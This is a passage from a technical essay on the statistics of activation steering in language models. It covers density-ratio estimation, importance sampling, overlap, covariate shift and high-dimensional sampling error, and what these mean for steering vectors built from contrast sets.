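Logistic probes and ODESteer fit a density ratio to samples, so theorems about density ratios apply to them directly. Most of these theorems don't apply to CAA, which only subtracts two averages. The theorems on covariate shift still do, because a vector computed from one mix of prompts can be wrong for another, however it was computed.

### Sample sizes that grow exponentially

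Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. For example, to estimate an average over positive activations, we could draw negative activations, weight each one by the ratio $r(a)$, and average the results. This procedure assumes that we know the ratio exactly, so any remaining difficulty comes from the gap between the distributions.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that accurate estimation takes roughly $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

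$$D = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_+}\left[\log r(a)\right].$$

$D$ is the average log ratio among positive examples, measured in nats. For two Gaussians with identity covariance, $D$ is half the squared distance between the means, so the sample size grows very quickly with distance.

| Distance between means (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | Approximate sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
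| 4 | 8 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 18 | 66 million |
| 10 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ |

An example with the negative mean at 0 and the positive mean at 6 shows why. The weight at $a$ is then $e^{6a-18}$, and its average over the negative distribution is exactly 1. Among 250 negative samples, the largest is typically about 2.8 and has a weight of about 0.3, so the average weight in the sample is only about 0.001. Most of the true average comes from activations around 6, but a negative sample exceeds even 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis use the average weight to prove that smaller samples fail.

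The threshold of 66 million samples is approximate, because the transition is wider when the log ratio varies more among positive examples. Here the log ratio has a standard deviation of 6, so the transition runs from roughly $e^{12}$ (160,000) to $e^{24}$ (26 billion) samples. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for a sequence of increasingly hard problems. The estimate converges to the true value if and only if $r(a)/n$ tends to zero for activations $a$ drawn from the positive distribution. With 66 million samples, $r(a)$ exceeds $n$ for half of the positive distribution. Reducing that share to about 2% takes 11 trillion samples, so $e^D$ is an underestimate for Gaussians.

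Steering methods rarely use importance sampling, and they have to estimate the ratio before they can use it. Kitazawa (2024), in *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, derives a lower bound on the error of that estimate. The bound contains the factor

$$N^{-1/d}\left(\frac{1}{L}\,e^{\frac{p-1}{p}D-1} - K\,\mathrm{diam}(\Omega)\right),$$

where $N$ is the size of the smaller sample, $p$ sets how heavily large errors count, $L$ and $K$ limit the steepness of the true log ratio and of the estimator, and $\mathrm{diam}(\Omega)$ is the width of the region that contains the data. For root-mean-square error, $p = 2$ and the exponential grows as $e^{D/2}$. For average absolute error, $p = 1$ and the exponential disappears, but $N^{-1/d}$ remains. At $d = 4{,}096$, halving that factor would take $2^{4096}$ times as many samples.

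Kitazawa's bound is less decisive than it appears from these numbers. It is uninformative when the subtracted term is the larger one, which can happen when the estimator is steep enough to match the true ratio. The slow rate $N^{-1/d}$ is also typical of estimators that assume little beyond smoothness, whereas linear log ratios form a much smaller family.

Liu describes methods that handle a large gap between two distributions in stages, by training classifiers on intermediate distributions. If a gap of six standard deviations is split into six equal steps, the divergence is only 0.5 nats per step. However, these methods need samples from the intermediate distributions, which ordinary contrast sets don't include.

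### Strict overlap in many dimensions

Small differences across many coordinates can add up to a large distance between means. Suppose the means differ by only 0.1 standard deviations in each of 4,096 independent coordinates. The two distributions would look nearly identical in any single coordinate, but the distance between their means is $0.1\times\sqrt{4096} = 6.4$ standard deviations, and the KL divergence is 20.5 nats.

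In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this for causal inference, where researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. Many causal inference methods require strict overlap, which means that the probability of treatment, given everything known about a person, lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta > 0$. The equivalent condition for a contrast set is that an ideal classifier gives every activation a probability of being positive between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. If the positive and negative sets are the same size and $\eta = 0.1$, the ratio of their densities must stay between 1/9 and 9.

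Under strict overlap, with equal-sized sets, the theorem limits the distance between the means:

$$\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert \le \sigma_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is a set's standard deviation along the direction in which it varies most, using whichever set gives the smaller value. At $\eta = 0.1$ the limit is $2.67\,\sigma_{\max}$.

To prove this, let $g$ be the projection of each activation onto the line through the two means. The difference in means then equals the average of $(g-\bar g)(r-1)$ over negative examples, where $\bar g$ is the negative mean of $g$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the standard deviation of $g$ times the root-mean-square of $r-1$. Strict overlap bounds the ratio $r$, and therefore also bounds the root-mean-square of $r-1$.

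The dimension $d$ does not appear in the limit on total distance, and the average difference per coordinate can be at most that limit divided by $\sqrt d$. With 4,096 coordinates and $\eta = 0.1$, this maximum is $0.042\,\sigma_{\max}$. If the coordinates are independent, $\sigma_{\max}$ stays constant as $d$ grows, so the average difference must shrink towards zero. If a few shared factors account for most of the variation, $\sigma_{\max}$ can grow as fast as $\sqrt d$, in which case the average difference need not shrink.

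High dimension alone therefore doesn't rule out overlap. D'Amour and colleagues also show that overlap in a summary of the data is enough when the summary contains all the information that distinguishes the groups. If a single projection of the activation contains all the information about which set the activation came from, the two sets need to overlap only in that projection.

Probe accuracy provides a simple test of strict overlap, which limits every classifier's accuracy to $1-\eta$. A probe that is 99% accurate across the whole population therefore rules out any $\eta$ above 0.01. Discarding the easy examples, which statisticians call trimming, would restore overlap but could remove most of the data. If the ideal classifier has an error rate of 1% and we keep only activations to which it assigns a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, at most 10% of the data remain.

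For steering, trimming would also remove the examples that show the behaviour most clearly. Causal inference treats a difference between the groups' means as a nuisance to correct, but in a contrast set that difference is the signal, and people choose examples to make it large. Strict overlap is too demanding even for simple cases. D'Amour and colleagues point out that any two different Gaussians in one dimension violate it. Without strict overlap we lose guarantees that hold for every possible distribution, but we can still estimate particular quantities, such as the difference in means.

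### Logistic regression on separable data

An unpenalised logistic probe has a finite best fit only if the positive and negative examples overlap, meaning that no flat boundary separates them. If one does, as with the bell curves at 5 and −5, scaling up a separating weight vector $\theta$ always improves the fit.

A penalty on the size of $\theta$ makes the estimate finite but also determines much of its value. For example, if we fit a probe without an intercept to one positive example at 1 and one negative example at −1, minimising the logistic loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$, then $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a weight of 2.13, which implies a density ratio of 8.4 at $a = 1$. With the same data, $\lambda = 0.001$ gives the same direction but a weight of 5.83 and an implied ratio of about 340.

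Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens without a penalty. After $t$ steps of gradient descent,

$$\theta(t) = \hat\theta\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat\theta$ points along the boundary's widest-margin direction and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. At the positive examples nearest the boundary, $\hat\theta^\top a = 1$, so the estimated ratio grows in proportion to $t$. After a million steps it is about a thousand times what it was after a thousand steps. The direction does settle, but slowly. Its error shrinks as $1/\log t$, so the same thousandfold increase in training only halves it.

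The probe's direction depends on how we fit it. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can give a different direction, and that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises a different kind of margin. The strength of the penalty also matters. Suppose the positive activations are $(1,3)$, $(1,3)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the negative ones are their mirror images through the origin. With a very strong penalty, the probe points almost along the difference in means, $(1,1.67)$. As the penalty goes to zero, its direction approaches the widest-margin direction, $(1,0)$, which is 59 degrees from the difference in means.

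Separation is normal for a small contrast set in a large model. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) calculated that if the labels are balanced and unrelated to the activations, the examples overlap only when there are more than $2d$ of them. For $d = 4{,}096$, that means about 8,200 examples, while Braun's 250 pairs contain only 500.

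*Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) explains that when there are fewer examples than dimensions, we can usually solve for a $\theta$ that gives every example exactly the score we want, even if the labels are shuffled. Perfect separation of the training examples therefore doesn't show whether the two populations overlap. Testing for overlap requires new examples.

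When the labels depend on the activations, or one label is more common, a dataset needs more than $2d$ examples before it stops being separable. If 90% of the labels are the same and the labels don't depend on the activations, the threshold is $d/n = 0.255$, or about 16,000 examples at $d = 4{,}096$. Candès and Sur checked this threshold in simulations with 4,000 examples. Every dataset was separable when $d/n$ was above 0.28, and none was when it was below 0.24.

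Candès and Sur assume that all the activations together follow one Gaussian distribution. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipsoids. Activations that form two distinct clusters fit neither assumption. If a flat boundary separates the two populations, samples from them will not overlap, however many examples there are.

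The number of examples needed also depends on the probe's input size. An attention head in Llama 2-7B outputs 128 numbers, so an ITI probe on one head needs only 256 examples to reach the no-signal threshold. ODESteer's 8,000 features would raise that number to 16,000, although polynomial features are not Gaussian and the theorem applies to them only loosely. Statisticians have corrections for the bias of logistic regression in high dimensions, but *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that the standard ones fail when the data are separable.

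### The ratio's value and its direction

Separation makes estimates of the density ratio's value unreliable, but the direction in which the ratio increases may still be recoverable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same distinction for separable classification, where the norm of $\theta$ diverges and only its direction has a meaningful limit.

If the two populations have no overlap, the true ratio is infinite at every positive example and zero at every negative one, so its logarithm has no finite gradient to estimate. The two means still exist, and their difference can be the right direction.

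*Genesis Steering* (2026) proves that the difference in means is an optimal steering direction when all the activations together follow an elliptical distribution and are positive above a threshold along one of its principal axes and negative below it. Within each class, every activation has an equally likely counterpart on the opposite side of the axis, so the components perpendicular to the axis cancel in the average. The difference in means therefore lies along the axis, which is the shortest path across the boundary between the classes.

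The result depends on the threshold lying along a principal axis. Take two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and call an activation positive when its first coordinate is above zero. The difference in means points along $(1,0.8)$, because positive activations also tend to have a high second coordinate. Multiplying this difference by the inverse covariance gives a vector along $(1,0)$, the direction that crosses the boundary in the shortest distance. Both directions are well defined even though the classes are perfectly separated, and the choice between them is the same as for overlapping Gaussians.

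Whether a bad ratio estimate harms steering depends on which part of the estimate the method uses.

| Use of the contrast set | Does it need the ratio's value? |
|---|---|
| CAA: add the difference in means | No |
| ITI: push along a probe's weights | No, if the user sets the strength separately |
| ODESteer: follow the normalised gradient | No, but it needs the direction at each activation |
| COBRAS: follow the normalised field | No, but it needs the direction at each activation |
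| Steer only while the estimated ratio is below a cutoff | Yes |
| Weight examples by an estimated ratio | Yes |

In ODESteer, Zhao and colleagues steer along the gradient of the fitted log ratio, rescaled to length 1, so multiplying the log ratio by 10 or adding a constant to it would change nothing. But errors in the relative sizes of the fitted slopes would change the direction at an activation. A flexible model can make such errors because it can separate the training data in many ways that imply different slopes between and beyond the two sets.

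A method that stopped steering once the log ratio turned positive would need accurate ratios only near 1. It wouldn't matter whether an activation far beyond that point had a ratio of 400 or 4 million. A cutoff at a ratio of 100 would be much more fragile. In the example with points at 1 and −1, the positive example passes that cutoff under one penalty and fails it under the other.

COBRAS avoids the problem in two ways. To decide how strongly to steer, Dalili and colleagues use the coefficient

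$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2\kappa\cos(x,\mu)}},$$

where $\mu$ is the normalised difference in means and $\kappa$ is a constant that the user chooses. The exponential is a density ratio under an assumed model. With $\kappa = 2$, an activation whose cosine with $\mu$ is 0.5 gets a coefficient of 0.12, and one at −0.5 gets 0.88. Because the user sets $\kappa$, a wide gap between the sets can't send it to infinity.

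To decide whether to steer, COBRAS scores how well the contrast set supports a prompt, then ranks that score among the scores of familiar prompts, with less support giving a higher percentile. Steering weakens above a chosen percentile. If that percentile is the 90th, a prompt with less support than 95% of the familiar ones gets half-strength steering. The ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be right even when their sizes are far off.

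### When deployment has a different mix of prompts

The gap discussed so far is between positive and negative activations. A gap between the contrast set and deployment causes a different error, which, unlike the first, affects the difference in means.

Let $\delta(x)$ be the average positive-minus-negative activation difference for prompts of type $x$. CAA averages $\delta(x)$ over the prompts in the contrast set, so the resulting vector depends on the mix of prompt types unless $\delta(x)$ is the same for all of them.

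Suppose a contrast set for cautious answers covers two topics, with $\delta = (1,0)$ for money and $\delta = (0,1)$ for health. If 90% of the pairs are about money, CAA's vector is $(0.9,0.1)$. If 90% of the questions in deployment are about health, the average difference there is $(0.1,0.9)$, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with CAA's vector. Collecting more pairs in the same proportions would make the estimate of $(0.9,0.1)$ more precise but would not correct this mismatch.

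Shimodaira's importance weights correct for this if only the topic proportions change and the difference within each topic stays the same. Each money pair gets a weight of $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, and each health pair gets $0.9/0.1 = 9$. The weighted average is then $(0.1,0.9)$, as required.

The correction costs precision. With 200 pairs, 180 are about money and 20 about health. The effective sample size is

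$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{200^2}{180\times 0.11^2+20\times 9^2} \approx 25.$$

If the differences for individual pairs vary equally in both topics, the reweighted vector is about as noisy as one computed from 25 pairs drawn directly from the deployment mix. Nearly all the information comes from the 20 health pairs.

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri) connects this loss to a general measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The average squared weight under the fitting distribution equals an exponentiated Rényi divergence, $d_2$, and the variance of the weights is $d_2-1$. In the example, $d_2 = 8.1$, and 200 divided by 8.1 again gives about 25. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes another effective sample size, based on the KL divergence, which is less sensitive to a few very large weights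 and is about 35 here.

Splitting the 200 pairs equally between the topics would avoid most of the loss, giving an effective sample size of 122 for the same deployment mix. The effective sample size would be at least 100 for any mix of the two topics, whereas with the 90/10 set it falls to 20 if every deployment question is about health. A balanced contrast set is therefore safer when the deployment mix is unknown.

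### Weights that are hard to estimate or have no effect

With two topics, we can compute the weights by counting prompts. Correcting for every difference between contrast and deployment activations requires the ratio of two densities in 4,096 dimensions, which brings back the earlier difficulties. The correction can fail even when the weights are known exactly, as Cortes and colleagues assume.

In one of their experiments, the training and deployment data came from different two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures. When the training standard deviation was 0.75 times the deployment standard deviation, weighted training quickly found a good classifier. At 0.3 times, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. For Gaussians, the variance of the weights becomes infinite once this ratio falls to about 0.71.

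A few extreme points can determine a weighted result even when the training and deployment data share a centre. In an example from Cortes and colleagues, both datasets are centred at 0, but the training data have standard deviation 1 and the deployment data have standard deviation 10. Only a few training points lie far from the centre, and each gets a weight nearly as large as the number of samples. A contrast set built from short, uniform prompts could have the same problem if deployment prompts vary much more.

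Weighting the examples also has no effect on the final direction of an unpenalised logistic probe trained by gradient descent on separable data. The probe converges to the widest-margin direction for any positive weights, and *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that the weights change only how quickly a linear model gets there. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) similarly found that weighting affected deep networks early in training, but that the effect faded as long as the network could separate the data. Penalising the size of the parameters restored some of the effect, but they saw no principled way to choose the penalty that gives the intended weighting.

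The difference in means has a practical advantage over a trained probe. Reweighting a contrast set always changes the average in the intended proportions, whether or not the positive and negative activations are separable, but it may have almost no effect on a probe if we train the probe for long enough.

A steering vector that is correct on average can still be wrong for individual prompts. The reweighted vector $(0.1,0.9)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the health difference but only 0.11 with the money difference, so it would be mostly irrelevant to the 10% of deployment questions about money. Correcting this requires a separate direction for each topic and enough pairs to estimate each one.

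### Prompts that are missing

Reweighting cannot supply prompts that the contrast set lacks. If all 200 pairs were about money, the weight for health would be 0.9 divided by zero. The data would be equally consistent with any health difference, including one that points the opposite way. Chatterjee and Diaconis rule out this case by assuming overlap.

Applying an estimate to prompts missing from the contrast set requires an assumption. D'Amour and colleagues note that if a treatment has the same effect on everyone, an estimate from people in the overlap region also applies to everyone else. The corresponding assumption for steering is that $\delta(x)$ is the same for missing prompts as for those in the contrast set. Failures on new inputs show that this assumption isn't always safe, and we can't check it with the contrast set alone.

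The gap can be hard to notice because it may be in token position rather than topic, as when the contrast set contains only activations at answer letters. Weighting the questions by subject would not close that gap. COBRAS can use its support score to detect an unfamiliar prompt and steer less on it, but Dalili and colleagues compute the score once, at the last prompt token, and reuse it for the whole response.

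## Theory of sampling error in high dimensions

Even with the right mix of prompts, a contrast set can give a poor direction if it is too small. A single average stabilizes quickly as examples are added, but a steering vector consists of thousands of averages, one for each coordinate. Small errors in each coordinate can add up to a total error larger than the activation difference that the target behaviour produces.

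### How well an estimated direction aligns with the true one

Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the population means and $s$ the difference we compute from $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative activations, all drawn independently. Then $s = \delta + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero over repeated samples. If both populations have covariance $\Sigma$, the expected squared length of the error is

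$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance, summed over all coordinates. In many dimensions a random error is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are nearly the two short sides of a right triangle, with $s$ as the long side. The cosine between $s$ and $\delta$ therefore satisfies

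$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)}.$$

Take $d = 4{,}096$, $\Sigma = I$ and a gap of $\lVert\delta\rVert = 6$.

| Examples per side | Expected squared error | Cosine with $\delta$ | Length of $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 163.8 | 0.42 | 14.1 |
| 250 | 32.8 | 0.72 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 16.4 | 0.83 | 7.2 |
| 5,000 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 6.1 |

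With 50 examples per side, each coordinate of $s$ has a standard error of 0.2, more than twice the typical true difference of about 0.09. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), for example, computes each direction from about 50 pairs of prompts.

Moving the two sets further apart makes the direction easier to estimate but the importance sampling ratio harder to estimate. At a gap of six standard deviations, the cosine with 50 examples per side is 0.42, and importance sampling needs at least 66 million samples. Doubling the gap to 12 raises the cosine to 0.68 and the sample size for importance sampling to about $2\times10^{31}$.

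A cosine of 0.42 is less harmful than it sounds if the error barely affects the model's output. Adding $s$ moves an activation by about 6 along $\delta$ and by 12.8 perpendicular to it, in a direction that depends on which examples we collected. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that a random direction hardly changed the judges' scores even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although this control used a single random seed. In a real model, however, sampling error falls mostly in the directions where activations vary most, and the model may well use those directions.

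Good classification doesn't guarantee good alignment either. Consider a classifier that assigns each new activation to the nearer of the two sample means. According to Raudys, in *Measures of Data and Classifier Complexity and the Training Sample Size*, its error when $\Sigma = I$ is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4d/(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 n)}}\right),$$

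where $n$ counts both classes together and $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The second factor is exactly the alignment cosine. With 50 examples per side the error is 10%, compared with 0.13% for the true direction. So a vector 65 degrees from the truth still classifies 90% of new activations correctly.

We can estimate how well a vector aligns with the population direction without knowing $\delta$. Two vectors from separate contrast sets of the same size have unrelated errors, so the cosine between them is about the square of each one's cosine with the population direction. In the example, two researchers with 50 examples per side would get vectors with a cosine of only 0.18. If the vectors from two halves of a contrast set have a cosine of $c$, the vector from the full set has a cosine of about $\sqrt{2c/(1+c)}$ with the population direction, or 0.97 when $c = 0.9$.

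### Why real activations can be easier

The number of dimensions enters the alignment formula only through the total variance. If 100 directions have variance 1 and the other 3,996 have variance 0.01, the total variance is 140 instead of 4,096, and 50 examples per side give a cosine of 0.93.

Concentrating the variance in a few directions helps when the gap is large compared with the spread in the noisiest directions, because the remaining directions then add little error. Concentration alone isn't enough. If we multiply every variance in this example by 29, the variance is just as concentrated, but the total returns to about 4,096 and the cosine to 0.42.

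A common measure of concentration is the participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) defines as

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes. It equals $d$ when all directions vary equally and 1 when all the variance lies along one axis. In the example with 100 noisy directions it is 195.

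Real models seem to concentrate their variance in a minority of dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the updates one layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream, collected over 4,096 tokens of ordinary text, cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the participation ratios of the subspaces it studied did not rise with model width, so wider models may not need proportionally more examples.

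Small samples exaggerate this concentration. A sample of 4,096 vectors drawn from an isotropic distribution in 4,096 dimensions has a participation ratio of about 2,048, and a sample of 100 has a ratio of about 98. A low participation ratio in a small contrast set is therefore weak evidence that the underlying activations are low-dimensional.

A vector's stability as examples are added is more direct evidence of sampling error. In the isotropic example, a vector from 100 examples per side would have a cosine of 0.67 with the vector from all 500. For most datasets, Braun's vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 in the same kind of comparison, so they must have had less noise relative to the gap between the two sides.

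The direction of the gap between the class means matters as well as its size. *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers* (Raudys, 1998) describes a problem with 100 variables in which the best possible error is 3%. Every pair of variables has correlation 0.3, and the means differ equally in every variable. The gap therefore lies along the noisiest direction, so much of the sampling error changes the estimated vector's length, not its direction. With five examples per class, a nearest-mean classifier reaches 3.2% error.

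In the other problem, the variables have slightly negative correlations, which leave almost no variance along the gap between the class means. The gap is only 0.04 long, but it is large compared with the variation in that direction. With 200 examples per class, the alignment formula gives a cosine of about 0.04, and Raudys calculates an error of 49.7%, which simulations confirm. A difference in means can therefore miss a behaviour that the model represents as a small but consistent shift in its activations.

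### Matched pairs, and errors that remain

The formula so far assumes independent examples. With matched pairs, each activation contains a part $c_i$ that comes from the shared prompt:

$$a_i^+ = c_i + e_i^+, \qquad a_i^- = c_i + e_i^-.$$

Subtracting one member of a pair from the other removes $c_i$ and the variance it contributes. If the two members have correlation $\rho$ in every direction, pairing multiplies the expected squared error by $1-\rho$. At $\rho = 0.9$, 50 pairs give a cosine of 0.83 in the isotropic example, the same as 500 independent examples per side. Subtraction does not remove prompt-to-prompt variation in how the behaviour changes the activation.

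Averaging over more pairs does not remove systematic differences between the two halves of a contrastive dataset. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, point out that differences in topic, style, formatting or response length can remain after pairing.

Such differences cause bias, whereas the error in the alignment formula is variance. If a confound adds a vector of length 3, perpendicular to $\delta$, in the isotropic example, the denominator of the formula increases by 9. With 50 independent examples per side, the cosine falls only from 0.424 to 0.415, a change too small to notice easily. With unlimited examples, it levels off at 0.89 instead of approaching 1. Beyond about 900 examples per side, the confound contributes more squared error than sampling does, and further examples mainly make the estimate settle on the same wrong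 direction more consistently.

### Estimates that are too long

The difference in means $s$ is an unbiased estimate of $\delta$, so its average over many contrast sets would approach $\delta$. But $s$ tends to be longer than $\delta$, because sampling errors of either sign add to its squared length on average. With 50 examples per side, $s$ has a length of about 14, while $\delta$ has a length of 6.

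In CAA with a multiplier of 1, the activation still moves by about the intended 6 along $\delta$, and the vector's extra length only adds movement perpendicular to $\delta$. Rescaling the vector to length 1 before choosing a strength, as Xenos and colleagues do, removes the extra length, but sampling error then weakens the intended push. At strength 6, a vector with cosine 0.42 to $\delta$ moves the activation by only 2.5 along $\delta$ and by 5.4 perpendicular to it. Two unit vectors from contrast sets of different sizes therefore steer the behaviour by different amounts at the same strength.

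We can correct the length by subtracting the expected squared error, estimated from the spread of the examples, from the squared length. In the isotropic example, this gives a corrected squared length of 199.8 − 163.8 = 36, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the corrected length usually lies between 5.6 and 6.4. We need far fewer examples to estimate the distance between the two means than to estimate the direction from one to the other.

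The bias in logistic probes is more serious. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, studied unpenalised logistic regression with 4,000 examples and 800 independent variables. The fitted coefficients centred on 1.5 times the true ones, although textbook theory treats the estimates as nearly unbiased. With ten examples per variable instead of five, the coefficients were still inflated by 17%. In the original setting, the estimates for variables with no effect had a standard deviation of 4.75, while the textbook formula predicts 2.66.

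The inflation multiplies the log of the density ratio, so the error in the ratio itself grows quickly. If the true ratio is 100, multiplying its log by 1.5 raises the estimated ratio to 1,000, even without the noise. Consistent with this, Sur and Candès found that the fitted model predicted near-certainty for cases that were far from certain.

Sampling error distorts the probe's direction much less. With five examples per variable, the cosine between the fitted and true coefficients, calculated from their figures, is about 0.84. The alignment formula gives 0.82 for the difference in means in the same setting, so the two methods recover the direction about equally well. But at $d = 4{,}096$, five examples per dimension means more than 20,000 examples, far more than a typical contrast set contains.

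### Separation that disappears on new examples

Suppose we draw two sets of 250 activations from the same isotropic noise distribution, with 4,096 dimensions and unit variance in each. The difference between their sample means will still be about $\sqrt{4{,}096\times 2/250} = 5.7$ long. If we project the same 500 activations onto the direction of that difference, the two sets will sit 5.7 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them will classify 99.8% correctly. On new activations, the expected gap is zero and the expected accuracy is 50%.

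The vector separates the examples that produced it because each example pulled its own side's mean slightly towards itself. The effect is worse in smaller samples, where each example has more influence. With 50 examples per side, the false gap between the sides is 12.8 standard deviations.

For independent noise with any covariance, the false gap in standard deviations is approximately

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)}.$$

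A participation ratio of 195 would reduce the false gap at 250 examples per side from 5.7 standard deviations to 1.2, which is still large enough to mislead someone looking at a plot. When there is a real difference, the false gap adds to it. In the isotropic example with $\lVert\delta\rVert = 6$ and 50 examples per side, the two sides of the contrast set appear 14 standard deviations apart along $s$, but new examples from the two sides are only 2.5 apart.

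Statistics computed from individual pairs can have the same flaw. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the positive-minus-negative differences and their mean. For 50 pairs of pure noise, it is about $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$ instead of zero, because the mean includes each difference we compare with it. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses the average cosine between different pairs, which is zero on average for noise.

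Tuning can also make steering look more reliable than it is. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* finds that the best layer for steering depends heavily on the concept and is rarely known in advance, so researchers have to search for it. Suppose steering works on 70% of questions at each of 32 layers, and we test every layer on 50 questions. If the results were independent, the best layer would score about 83% on average, with the excess over 70% due to chance. In practice, layers tend to succeed on many of the same questions, which reduces the excess, but trying several strengths at every layer increases it.

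The remedy is to use three separate sets of questions for extracting the vector, choosing the settings and measuring the final effect. When there are few questions, cross-validation is a compromise. Xenos and colleagues tune their settings for each concept by three-fold cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, then take a majority vote across the folds. Because every prompt contributes to the vote, the measured effect may still be somewhat optimistic. They also report results with the method's two main settings fixed in advance, so those two are not tuned on the evaluation prompts.

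### When a cruder estimator wins

The difference in means omits the $\Sigma^{-1}$ factor in the log-ratio direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. With enough data this omission can reduce accuracy, but with little data it can help, because $\Sigma$ is much harder to estimate than $\delta$.

A covariance matrix estimated from a contrast set of 500 activations has rank at most 498. In 4,096 dimensions, that leaves 3,598 directions with zero estimated variance, so the matrix can't be inverted. The usual workaround is a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only within the 498 directions that the sample covers. If the true covariance is the identity, those directions are random and contain only about 12% of the squared length of $\delta$. Any steering vector confined to them therefore has a cosine of at most about 0.35 with $\delta$, while the difference in means from the same data reaches 0.72.

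*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) proves a general result of this kind. It compares Fisher's rule, which uses the full estimated covariance, with the independence rule, which keeps each coordinate's variance but sets all correlations to zero. When every coordinate has the same variance, the independence rule's direction is the difference in means.

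Their theorem concerns the worst case over a class of Gaussian problems in which the populations are at least $c$ apart, measured in a way that allows for the covariance. If the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule approaches 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The worst-case error of the independence rule approaches

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{K_0}}{1+K_0}\,c\right),$$

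provided that the number of examples grows faster than the logarithm of the dimension. $K_0$ is the largest possible ratio between the highest and lowest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. With no correlations, $K_0 = 1$ and the rule is optimal. Bickel and Levina give a rough value of 30 for a leukaemia dataset. At $c = 6$, this would put the worst-case error at 14%, far above the optimal 0.13% but also far below 50%.

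This theorem has limited implications for steering because it requires bounded eigenvalues, and the concentrated variance that makes a mean easy to estimate can violate that requirement. Bickel and Levina show that if every pair of variables has the same positive correlation, $K_0$ grows without limit and in the worst case the independence rule also does no better than chance. Raudys's easy problem has exactly this covariance, but its gap lies along the shared direction, and the difference in means needs only five examples per class. So the method can work well for a particular gap even when the theorem's guarantee fails.

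The theorem also restricts the class means so that an estimator can recover them even as the dimension grows. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* shows that without such a restriction, even the independence rule can do no better than guessing, because errors accumulate in the estimated means. Similarly, in the alignment formula, adding coordinates in which the two sets do not differ raises $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ and leaves $\delta$ unchanged, so the cosine falls towards zero unless the sample grows too.

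Estimating the full covariance can still add a lot of error when there are more examples than dimensions. In Raudys's approximation, Fisher's rule has an extra factor of $1 + d/(n-d)$ under the square root. In the isotropic case with 2,500 examples per class, the error rate is 0.2% for the nearest-mean rule and 11% for Fisher's rule. With 10,000 per class, the rates are 0.15% and 0.41%.

Fisher's rule is more accurate than the nearest-mean rule when correlations matter enough and there is enough data. In Raudys's difficult problem, where the nearest-mean rule performed close to chance with 200 examples per class, Fisher's rule had an error of 5.8%.

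Shrinkage lets us move between the two extremes. It replaces the sample covariance $S$ with

$$\hat\Sigma = w\,m\,I + (1-w)\,S,$$

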